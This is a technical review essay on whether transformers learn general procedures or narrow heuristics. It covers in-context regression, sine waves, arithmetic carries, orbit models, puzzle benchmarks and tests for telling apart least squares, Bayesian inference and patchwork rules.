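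Forecasts of exponential growth clearly failed, even though each value is a constant multiple of the last, a simpler linear rule than a sine follows. The correct forecasts lie outside the range of the past values, which may be the main difficulty, as it was for the small transformers that couldn't extend a line to larger outputs. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series improved several measures by more than 50%, so the way the model rescales its inputs doesn't make exponential growth impossible to forecast.

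The same study includes an even simpler test, in which a second series already contained the future of the first, so copying from it would have given a nearly perfect forecast. On random walks, however, adding the second series reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a naive forecast. In a similar test with NVIDIA's share price, access to future prices reduced the error of an 840-parameter linear model by 62% and Chronos-2's error by 6%. The linear model had the advantage of being trained on the task, but Chronos-2 still missed a relationship that a linear learner could have used.

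Frequency may matter for these models as well. Srivastava, Bihl and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, trained small probes to read the frequency of pure sine waves from Chronos's internal vectors. They report that the vectors may represent frequency less well in parts of the range. A probe can show whether information is present, but not how the model uses it in a forecast.

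### A random rule and a retrieval task

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Qixun Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B after their work on models trained from scratch. They drew random words from the model's vocabulary and assigned each word one of ten arbitrary labels. An embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, represents each word at the model's input. To choose the word's label, they multiplied the first 30 of these numbers by a random matrix to get a score for each label, then used the label with the highest score.

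Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed close to 10%, the level of chance. It did much better on a retrieval version, in which the same ten word-label pairs repeated 20 times, so the model could copy each label from an earlier occurrence. Llama-2-7B behaved similarly, and its accuracy on repeated pairs rose quickly once the first ten had appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models may struggle to learn new mappings from context but are good at retrieval.

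One objection is that the task is unnatural. Nothing in ordinary text depends on the first 30 numbers of an embedding, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the other 4,066 are irrelevant. By a rough calculation, if all the numbers vary about equally, a linear learner using all 4,096 would reach only about 13% accuracy after 200 examples, while one restricted to the relevant 30 would reach roughly 50%. Llama's result is close to what a sound linear learner using all 4,096 numbers would achieve, so it is weak evidence that the model can't learn a new linear rule.

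Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on the task to show that it isn't inherently too hard, and the model learned it well. But they used embeddings with only 20 numbers, so the model never had to find a few relevant numbers among thousands. The control shows that a transformer can learn a small version of the task through training, but it doesn't show that Llama had enough information to solve the large one.

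Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B word tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating from English to French, but reversed the letters of every answer. In the antonym task, the correct output for "hot" would be "dloc", which is "cold" backwards. The model was more likely to reverse the word it was given and answer "toh". They interpret this as a bias toward the more familiar task. It could also be that finding a word and then spelling it backwards is hard without first writing the word down.

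### One pass, written reasoning and code

When a language model outputs a number immediately, it can use only a fixed number of layers to compute each token. If it reasons in writing first, every intermediate result it writes becomes part of its input, so it can carry out a much longer calculation. If it can write and run code, it only has to choose a type of function, and a program does the fitting. The same model may therefore use three very different procedures on the same examples.

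Vacareanu and colleagues give an example from the line-plus-waves function. For an input of 31.34, the correct output was 30.86, and Claude 3 Opus gave 30.91 when told to output only a number. Without that instruction, it wrote that the data had a strong linear trend, gave the line 0.9102x + 12.1615 and predicted 40.69. A line was the wrong type of function, and the model also fitted it incorrectly, since the true least-squares line would have given 33.34. This is a single prompt given to a 2024 model, so it can't show that reasoning usually makes predictions worse.

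In another example, the same model wrote out a regression formula and gave its result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54. The formula actually comes to about 3,616. (Vacareanu and colleagues give 4,070.70, apparently because they dropped a minus sign.) The model must have reached its answer some other way, so a written explanation is poor evidence of the procedure behind a prediction. Lei and Cooper likewise found that models couldn't always describe the trends in their own numerical predictions.

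Newer methods combine words, reasoning and numbers. In one example from *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026), a model receives 20 points with inputs between −2 and 0 and must predict the function for inputs up to 2. The prompt describes the function as periodic with a linear trend and instructs the model to think about its shape first. This tests extrapolation, but the model doesn't have to identify the function class from the numbers because the prompt supplies it.

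A language model that writes and runs code avoids most of the numerical problems. A program that fits A sin(x + ρ) to the five sine points returns 0.14, and one that fits a line through the origin returns 1.29. Both also work if the outputs are ten times larger, a change that greatly increased the small transformers' errors. Any remaining errors would come from a bug or from the choice of function. Even a correct answer wouldn't show that the network can fit a sine internally, because the program does the fitting.

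The studies above that report numerical results mostly tested models such as Claude 3, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, without code, so they probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, especially with tools. It would be useful to give one current model the same points in all three modes, without mentioning sines in the prompt. If it answered 1.29 immediately and 0.14 with code, the answer with code would clearly show knowledge of sine waves, but the immediate answer would still be consistent with fitting a line.

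## Learned procedures that break down in arithmetic, reasoning and physics

In the regression experiments, we can calculate what a sound procedure would predict on unfamiliar data and compare its errors with the model's. The same comparison is useful for other models that did well in training but failed when the test was changed. In some well-known cases, the test differed from training in more than one way, and in others the model had learned a sound procedure other than the one researchers expected.

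### A sine wave beyond the trained range

In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to compute sin x for inputs between −3π and 3π, three full waves. Both the transformer and FANformer, a version with components designed for periodic data, failed on inputs outside that range.

This task is very different from learning a new sine wave from a prompt. The function is always sin x, so the prompt contains no examples and the model has to store the function in its parameters. The test changes the input range and keeps the function, the reverse of Yadlowsky and colleagues' frequency test, so a model could easily pass one and fail the other.

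A correct procedure would subtract 2π until the input fell within the trained range. For x = 12, one subtraction gives 5.72, where the sine is −0.54, a value the model learned in training. But nothing in the training data requires this step. A function that equals sin x between −3π and 3π and zero everywhere else would have the same training error. The failure shows that training didn't favor the periodic solution, but a transformer may still be able to represent one.

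The number format adds a second problem. Liu, Li and colleagues wrote each input as ten characters, such as +3.1415926. Training inputs went no higher than 3π, about 9.42, so they all had one digit before the decimal point. Inputs of 10 or more need two, which shifts the decimal point and changes the place value of the digits around it. These inputs were therefore unfamiliar in layout as well as in the part of the wave they covered. Training on inputs from 20 to 60 and testing from 60 to 100 would at least keep the decimal point in place.

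#### Combining two repeating sequences

Most of the study used repeating sequences of digits. The model received two short sequences and had to repeat each until both ended together, then add them digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The training sequences were 4 to 14 digits long, but Liu, Li and colleagues held out every pair in which both lengths were between 8 and 11. The table shows the share of digits each model got right, where guessing would give 10%.

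| Model | Trained pairs of lengths | Held-out pairs | Lengths outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 3 layers | 94.7% | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| Transformer, 7 layers | 99.9% | 57.2% | 32.7% |
| FANformer, 5 layers | 89.5% | 41.7% | 19.4% |
| RWKV, 5 layers | 64.4% | 62.6% | 60.4% |

The held-out pairs are the clearest evidence against a general rule, because the model had seen each length in other pairs. Lengths outside the range also change the size of the answer. Sequences of 15 and 16 digits produce a 240-digit answer, while the longest in training had 182 digits.

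RWKV, a recurrent network that processes the digits one at a time, did almost as well on new lengths as on familiar ones. Liu, Li and colleagues discounted this result because RWKV had not fitted its training data well enough. That seems premature, because its accuracy on new lengths was far above guessing and above that of every transformer. It may have learned a rough version of the general rule, while the transformers learned an accurate rule for the pairs they had seen.

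They also argue mathematically that transformers can't represent such combined rules. The argument covers only rotary position encoding, which encodes how far apart two symbols are in these transformers. As they acknowledge, it leaves out other components such as self-attention, so it doesn't rule out a transformer learning the task.

### Addition by heuristics

People add long numbers column by column and carry when a column reaches ten. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a comparable procedure in four language models, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They copied internal values from one prompt into another to see which parts of each model affected the answer. In the second half of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

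Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Several such neurons together can narrow down the answer. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 and another for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and one more could pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

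They also tested whether the patterns mattered by switching off the neurons for one pattern. This lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points, from an average of 95%, on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so a lack of them did not cause the mistakes, but together those neurons contributed less to the correct answer.

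Nikankin and colleagues explain how a model adds familiar numbers but don't test unfamiliar ones. All operands and results were between 0 and 1,000, and Llama3-8B represents each of those numbers as a single token. Column addition would be an odd procedure for a model that doesn't receive the digits separately, and the researchers say that studying a model with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

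#### One mechanism for several tasks

Simple neurons can also perform one general calculation together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February. It used the same 28 neurons in one layer to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Groups of these neurons tracked the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10, much as the last digit of a number repeats every ten.

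Feucht and colleagues found strong evidence for a shared mechanism by copying the intermediate sum from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then often answered 14 and sometimes 114, perhaps because the month questions never require a hundreds digit. The mechanism works across topics but may cover only a limited range of numbers.

The same method can locate a mistake. The model got 82% of the month questions right when adding 12 months or fewer, and most of its errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the year. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied value still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the addition worked and the conversion to a month failed, which a score for final answers would not show.

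Longer sums introduce another kind of error. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes language models as adding by rounding a continuous, noisy carry signal. Suppose a model estimates the carry into the thousands column by adding the numbers formed by the last three digits, dividing by 1,000 and rounding down. For 2,499 + 3,500, the estimate should be 0.999, which gives a carry of 0. For 2,499 + 3,501, it should be 1.000, which gives a carry of 1. An error of 0.002 is enough to make the thousands digit wrong by one. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that errors in ten-digit addition tend to fit this pattern. If this account is right, the model has a reasonable procedure that is too imprecise when a sum is close to the point where the carry changes.

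### When addition extends to longer numbers

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry that can occur in column addition, so a learner that applied the same rule to every column could add numbers of any length.

The models failed even when the numbers were no larger than those in training. In training, a sum looked like 49+07=056. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 0.08%. These models learn separate parameters for each position in the text, so moving a digit one place can change how the model processes it.

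Including the longer layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44%, but the model still got almost no real three-digit sums right. It had learned to use the hundreds digit of the answer as a carry flag. When both numbers are below 100, that digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. The flag is always correct in training, so nothing there teaches a model that the hundreds column can contain digits of its own.

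Shintani then added examples that contradicted the flag. The model stopped preferring the flag digit, but accuracy on three-digit sums rose only to 2.5–4.5%. It often got the upper digits right but attached the wrong lower digits. In later training, examples of joining the two correctly raised accuracy from 31–42% to 54–70%, depending on the carries. Most of this evidence comes from networks with one layer and only 16 numbers per internal vector, so these obstacles may appear in a different order in larger models.

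Training on related tasks can also help. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that a transformer trained only to add numbers in reverse digit order failed on numbers longer than those in its training data. When it also trained on related tasks with longer inputs, it could often add numbers of that length. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication formed an explicit internal representation of the carry when the number format suited it. The paper attributes the heuristics in large language models to training data that never required systematic carrying.

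#### Learning the steps with an external grid

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) had notable success on longer numbers with small recurrent networks that operate on a grid of symbols. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighboring cell. The networks were trained on records of a hand-built program doing schoolbook addition or multiplication. These records included every read, write and move, but not the program's internal states.

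Trained on 250 examples of decimal addition with numbers of up to three digits, the networks could add 5,000-digit numbers. Trained on 10,000 examples of multiplication with numbers of up to five digits, they could multiply 1,000-digit numbers. According to Papazov and colleagues, transformers can usually handle only two to seven times the training length, even with special formats and written intermediate steps. The researchers also extracted a discrete program from the trained networks and proved that it performs exactly the intended algorithm. Proving the same of the networks themselves requires extra assumptions, which the researchers checked by experiment.

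This design removes most of the shift. A network that processes one cell at a time handles the same few situations in a 5,000-digit sum as in a three-digit one, only more often, and the grid supplies as much memory as the problem needs. Training also demonstrates every step. In both respects it resembles the BaseConv model that learned a single gradient step and ran in a loop. These successes are good evidence that networks can learn exact steps, but weaker evidence about whether a network would find the steps from questions and answers alone.

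Random tests can miss errors in long sums. Papazov and colleagues report that an earlier network, the Neural GPU, handled random binary sums 100 times longer than those in training but failed on sums with long chains of carries. In binary, a carry passes through a column only if the two digits differ, which happens half the time with random digits. The chance of a carry passing through 30 given columns in a row is about one in a billion, so a random test would almost never include such a chain. To check for this failure, Papazov and colleagues added sums in which each number repeats one digit.

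A language model that writes out its reasoning has something like this grid, because it can read its earlier steps. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied additions of up to six digits at three stages in the training of Olmo-3-7B. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning. The two earlier versions also answered more accurately when given the final version's reasoning text than when using their own.

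The carries inside the model were harder to interpret. Dalton could read them from the model's internal vectors, but changing those vectors to flip a carry produced the expected answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and the sun. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then changed the task, and fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on a planet,

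F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. The search produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on separate heuristics for different data. For comparison, a simple nearest-neighbor method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

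That comparison is unequal because the transformer never received the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, since the sun pulls a heavier planet more strongly but the planet is harder to accelerate by the same factor. The planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000, so even a perfect Newtonian model couldn't have calculated the size of the force from the orbit alone. The fine-tuning data made the task possible by including two force values from each test system, but the model would have had to use them to work out a separate constant for each system.

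Two other experiments avoid most of this problem. In one, the model predicted the direction and relative size of the force on the planets of our solar system. Neither quantity depends on the planet's mass, but the predictions were still poor. In the other, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so the motion of both bodies reveals their masses. The implied force law was m₁/exp(r), which is wrong, although it does grow with one mass and shrink with distance.

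#### Whether fine-tuning caused the failure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the model already had. They left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear formula that predicted the force from the model's internal vectors. On unfamiliar orbits, the correlation with the true force was 0.91. After they fine-tuned the whole model, it was 0.05.

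The fine-tuning data may explain the damage. Every system in it had a star of the same mass, so the model could fit the data without much of what it had learned from more varied orbits. In a separate test on simulated supernovas, fine-tuning instead made a model that had learned little seem competent, with an average error of 18% compared with 140% for the linear formula. Performance after fine-tuning can therefore understate or overstate what a model had learned beforehand.

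Being able to read the force from the model doesn't show that the model used it to predict orbits. Force is a fairly simple nonlinear function of position, and a large network computes many such functions for other reasons. Internò and colleagues compared their result with a linear formula applied to the raw positions, which reached a correlation of 0.45, but a linear formula cannot represent 1/r². An untrained network of the same design would be a better comparison. Internò and colleagues also tested only whether the information was present, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model relied on it when learning something new.

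#### Fitting an ellipse

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors. A linear readout of position from those tokens reached an R² of only 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead trained smaller models on continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions so that the models learned to correct small errors.

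What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the properties of the orbit's ellipse were easy to read from the internal vectors (R² of about 0.998), and the force was harder to read (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was easier to read than the ellipse's properties, with an R² of about 0.999.

Both procedures make sense. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is a short time step, Newton's law gives

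r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³·Δt².

A model with two positions has little choice but to compute the last term, which is the effect of gravity. A model with 100 positions can use the shape of the orbit. For an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the distance to the sun satisfies

|r| = ℓ − e₁x − e₂y,

where x and y are the planet's coordinates and ℓ, e₁ and e₂ are constants for that orbit. This is a linear function of the coordinates, so least squares can find the constants from a few points. Such a model would be an in-context learner that fits a new ellipse for every prompt, then works out how far along it the planet will have moved.

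The longer context also gave more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Fitting ellipses was therefore the better procedure for the orbits in training, but it would fail if something suddenly pushed the planet, since the earlier points would belong to a different ellipse. The two-position model could recover after a couple of steps. Testing the models with such a push would distinguish the procedures more clearly than asking for forces.

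Vafa and colleagues also gave a related task to three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly did poorly at predicting the remaining forces. In the prompt printed in the paper, multiplying each given force by the squared distance gives about 0.0212, so a learner with 1/r² as a feature would need only one example. The difficulty was finding that feature, as it is for a linear learner on a sine wave.

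### Puzzles that need many moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, tested language models on puzzles of increasing size. They compared models that write out long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues interpret as a fundamental limit.

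One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The expected procedure for N disks is short. The player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. But carrying it out takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

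A model that followed a fixed procedure with rare slips would show a similar collapse. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and one wrong move spoils the solution. It would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. Falling accuracy on complete solutions is therefore weak evidence that a model stopped following the procedure. The position of the first wrong move would be more informative. If slips become more common per move in larger puzzles, something other than the length of the solution is responsible.

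*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objects that the models could only write answers of limited length, and that the automatic scoring marked them as failing some puzzles that have no solution. If each move takes ten tokens, a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi solution requires about 330,000 tokens, so a model may stop because the answer doesn't fit. The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves. Such a program would show that a model can specify the procedure, though not that it can carry out thousands of steps without a mistake.

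These objections don't explain every failure. An impossible puzzle should count neither for nor against a model, and a length limit matters only when the solution is long. According to the comment itself, solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because some puzzles with short solutions require much more search. Failures on solvable puzzles with short solutions would still be evidence of weak reasoning.

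### Proofs by frontier models

Failures in small models don't set a limit on what frontier models can do. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that language models can prove mathematical theorems, and in 2026 frontier models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results would be very hard to explain if transformers couldn't reason beyond their training examples, as breakdowns on longer sums or unfamiliar waves might suggest.

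Most of the small models had to answer in a single pass, after training on one narrow family of problems. Frontier models have far more varied training, and they can write thousands of intermediate steps, check their work, try another approach or run a program.

Proofs and arithmetic tests also have different standards of success. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts, while a test of long addition usually scores a single attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, but the same success rate on an addition test would look like complete failure. So the proofs don't show that a frontier model adds reliably without tools, or that it uses column addition internally.

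### Failures with the same cause

Several of these failures occurred because the test inputs relied on parameters that training had barely adjusted. The clearest example is the addition model's failure on a new layout. The sine model may have failed on an extra digit before the decimal point for the same reason, as may Hill and colleagues' regression model on unfamiliar input directions. Training on the new format can help without teaching the model any new mathematics, as it did when Shintani included the longer layout in training.

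The carry flag has a different cause. It is a rule that fits the training data perfectly but fails elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned the models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the right next moves, which was all the original training had required. Hill and colleagues' model with confined weights is another example. More training data of the same kind can't correct such a rule, but a few examples that contradict it might.

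Accuracy drops suddenly as puzzles get longer and as the outputs in regression problems get larger, but accumulated errors can explain only the first. In a long puzzle, the chance of a perfect answer can fall even if the error rate per step stays the same. When Liu, Grogan and colleagues made the regression outputs ten times larger, the relative error of a single prediction rose about a thousandfold, although the number of steps did not change.

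A linear learner's failure on a sine wave resembles the failure of an orbit model that fits ellipses when researchers use it to predict forces, because both models apply a sound procedure to the wrong kind of problem. The failure beyond 3π has little in common with these, because the model has no examples to fit there. Vafa and colleagues' own orbit model is harder to classify, since coarse coordinates, damage from fine-tuning and a reliance on ellipses would each lead to poor force predictions.

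## Whether failure shows a narrow heuristic

A wrong prediction on a sine wave can look like proof that a model never learned how to learn. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A model with a general learning procedure would predict new kinds of function correctly.
2. A model trained on linear functions gets sine waves wrong.
3. So the model has no general learning procedure.
4. A model with no general learning procedure must rely on a narrow heuristic.
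5. So the model relies on a narrow heuristic.

Step 2 is usually true, but steps 1 and 4 are both mistaken.

### What "general" means

The error in step 1 is confusing the examples a procedure accepts with the functions it can return. Least squares accepts examples at any scale and from any function, but it returns only linear functions. If sin x and cos x were added as features, it could return waves too, using the same rule to find the weights. The range of functions a learner can fit therefore doesn't show whether its fitting rule is sound.

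No procedure could satisfy step 1 in full, because a few examples never determine a function. The five sine points also lie on the curve

sin x + (x − 0.5)(x − 1)(x − 1.5)(x − 2)(x − 2.5),

which equals 3.89 at the input 3, where the sine equals 0.14. Any procedure that gets one of these right gets the other wrong.

A weaker version of step 1 is true. A model that follows a procedure makes that procedure's predictions on every set of examples, including the wrong predictions. Step 2 should therefore measure the gap between the model's output and the procedure's output, rather than the error on the sine wave.

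### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Even a clear gap doesn't justify step 4. An eight-digit calculator can't display the answer to 99,999,999 + 1, but it still uses a general method for addition. Similarly, a transformer might compute least squares well for numbers of the sizes it saw in training and badly for others.

This possibility helps reconcile two sets of results. When only the target function changed, models trained on linear functions behaved much like linear regression. Wang and colleagues' model did about as well on ReLU networks as a fitted linear function, and its error peaked at 20 examples. When the inputs or the scale changed, similar models departed from least squares even though the targets were still linear. Tripling the inputs raised the error of Garg and colleagues' model nearly a thousandfold, and Hill and colleagues' model failed on input directions absent from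 training.

The results are compatible because a transformer receives only the numbers in its prompt, and these can resemble its training data even when the target function is new. Wang and colleagues drew their test inputs from the training distribution. In 20 dimensions, some linear function fits any set of up to 20 examples exactly, so a short prompt from a ReLU network could have come from a linear function, though perhaps one with unusually large weights. Ruling out every linear function takes at least 21 examples. Tripling the inputs, by contrast, changes nearly every number the model receives.

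Some departures from least squares also come from a different procedure working as designed. One example was the gradient step with a fixed size, and another is GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found to match stacks of several linear attention layers. GD++ multiplies each input by I − γXᵀX, where γ is a fixed number, to make the inputs more equal in size across directions. If the squared inputs add up to 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and γ is 0.05, the multipliers are 0.55 and 0.95. The ratio between the two sums then falls from 9 to about 3, which makes the next gradient step more effective. If all the inputs triple, the multipliers become −3.05 and 0.55 and the ratio rises to about 277, so a model that followed GD++ perfectly would do badly on those inputs.

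### Four explanations and how to separate them

*Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent and Bayesian inference as competing accounts of in-context learning. For a model that predicts well on familiar linear functions, at least four explanations are worth separating:

- An exact procedure: the model computes least squares, or another standard linear method, on any examples.
- A regional approximation: the model approximates such a method for numbers of familiar size and loses accuracy elsewhere.
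- Bayesian inference: the model averages over its training functions, weighted by how common they were and how well they fit the prompt.
- A patchwork: the model applies different rules to different kinds of prompt, like the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found.

The table gives a test for each pair. The tests on slopes assume long prompts and some noise in training.

| Explanations | Test | Expected results |
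|---|---|---|
| Exact procedure or regional approximation | Multiply all the example outputs by 10 | Exact: the relative error stays the same. Regional: it grows. |
| Exact procedure or Bayesian inference | Train on slopes from 1 to 2, test on slope 5 | Least squares: about 5. Bayesian: about 2. |
| Exact procedure or patchwork | Keep the inputs and query fixed, and use outputs y, then z, then y + z | Exact: the last prediction is the sum of the other two. Patchwork: it often isn't. |
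| Regional approximation or Bayesian inference | Train on slopes from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, test on slope 0.5 | Regional: about 0.5. Bayesian: about 1. |
| Regional approximation or patchwork | Increase the outputs in small steps | Regional: the error grows smoothly. Patchwork: it may jump where one rule replaces another. |
| Bayesian inference or patchwork | Make some slopes more common in training, then give one noisy example | Bayesian: the prediction moves by the amount that Bayes' rule gives. Patchwork: it has no reason to. |

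The test with y + z is especially useful for sine waves. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all pass it, even when all their predictions are wrong, so an experimenter doesn't have to guess which of them the model uses.

Existing results count against some of these explanations. An exact procedure wouldn't produce the millionfold excess error that Liu, Grogan and colleagues measured after multiplying the outputs by 10. Purely Bayesian inference can't explain why Goddard and colleagues' models succeeded on functions excluded from their training. A regional approximation fits most of the evidence on models with varied training, but it fits Naim, Bolte and Asher's results less well. Their model got worse as soon as the inputs became negative, and a region with such a sharp edge looks more like a patchwork.

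### Akyürek and colleagues' comparisons and probes

Bayesian inference and an exact procedure sometimes give identical predictions. For normally distributed weights and noisy outputs, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers with this formula on problems with eight inputs. At all five noise levels they tried, the transformer's predictions were closest to ridge regression with the correct λ. When σ²/τ² was 1/4, the average squared difference from the correct ridge regression was 0.000033, and the difference from least squares was about 46 times larger.

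The comparison measured the gap between predictions instead of comparing errors, so the match is good evidence about the function that the model computes. But the test prompts came from the training distribution, where an exact procedure, a good regional approximation and Bayesian inference would all look the same.

The algorithm that best matched the model also depended on the model's depth. Without noise, one-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent (though not very close), models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares. A shallow model's failure on a new function is therefore poor evidence about what a deeper one has learned from the same data.

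Akyürek and colleagues then looked for intermediate results inside a 16-layer model by training probes on its internal vectors, using problems with four inputs. The probes could recover Xᵀy, the sum of the inputs weighted by their outputs, from about layer 7, and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. A linear method would compute them in this order. Probes did much worse at recovering Xᵀy from a control model trained on a single fixed function, a task that did not require learning from prompts.

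These probes make a pure nearest-neighbor rule unlikely, but they can't distinguish between linear methods, since least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent all use Xᵀy. The successful probes were also nonlinear, so they may have done some of the computation themselves. Like the Chronos probes, they can't show whether the model uses the information they decode.

### What a hand-built construction proves

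Many papers in this field choose a transformer's parameters by hand so that it carries out a known algorithm. Such a construction proves that the architecture can represent the algorithm and sets an upper limit on the model size required.

A construction shows that some parameters let a transformer run an algorithm, but not that training finds them, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. It also isn't evidence for one algorithm over another, because constructions exist for many. For linear regression, Akyürek and colleagues constructed transformers that run gradient descent and a version of ridge regression that adds one example at a time. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs one that approximates Newton's method for logistic regression, which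 predicts yes-or-no outcomes.

Trained models can also work with shorter internal vectors than the constructions require. Akyürek and colleagues' ridge construction needs vectors whose length grows with the square of the number of inputs, so roughly 64 numbers for 8 inputs and 256 for 16. Their trained models came close to ridge regression with vectors of only 16 and 32 numbers, so those models were not using the construction.

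A construction is most useful as a hypothesis about the trained parameters. Von Oswald and colleagues tested theirs by averaging its parameters with those of a trained layer, and the error did not change. That result is much stronger than the existence proof, but it covers only one layer of linear attention. The match was worse with softmax attention and normalization.

### Gradient descent or a faster method

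Full transformers seem to converge too quickly to be using plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares a 12-layer model with gradient descent and Iterative Newton, a method that repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse in the least-squares formula.

With a single input variable, let s be the sum of the squared inputs and m the current estimate of 1/s. Each Newton iteration computes

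m′ = 2m − s·m²,

which squares the share of the slope that is still missing, 1 − s·m. Starting from 0.5, the missing share becomes 0.25, then 0.0625, 0.0039 and 0.000015. Gradient descent that halves the missing share at every step needs 15 steps to get as far, and the number of steps it needs roughly doubles with every further Newton iteration.

Fu and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained a new output step for each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose errors best matched the layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

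They also trained on inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the others, with new directions in every prompt. The transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

The growth in matching steps is better evidence than the overall similarity scores. The transformer's errors had a similarity of 0.991 to those of Newton's method and 0.957 to those of gradient descent, where 1 is a perfect match. But with fewer than 20 examples no method can recover the function, so all reasonable methods share much of their error. Even the errors of an LSTM, an older kind of network whose predictions didn't improve from layer to layer, had a similarity of 0.920 to those of Newton's method.

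Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that corrects for differences between input directions. BFGS, another fast method, matched the layers in a similar way. They also acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can converge this quickly by approximating the inverse implicitly. The dispute is therefore mostly about plain gradient descent, which describes these models poorly.

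The trained model can't have learned the paper's own construction, either. That construction needs k + 8 layers to run k Newton iterations, so 12 layers would allow only four, but it took 21 to match the trained model.

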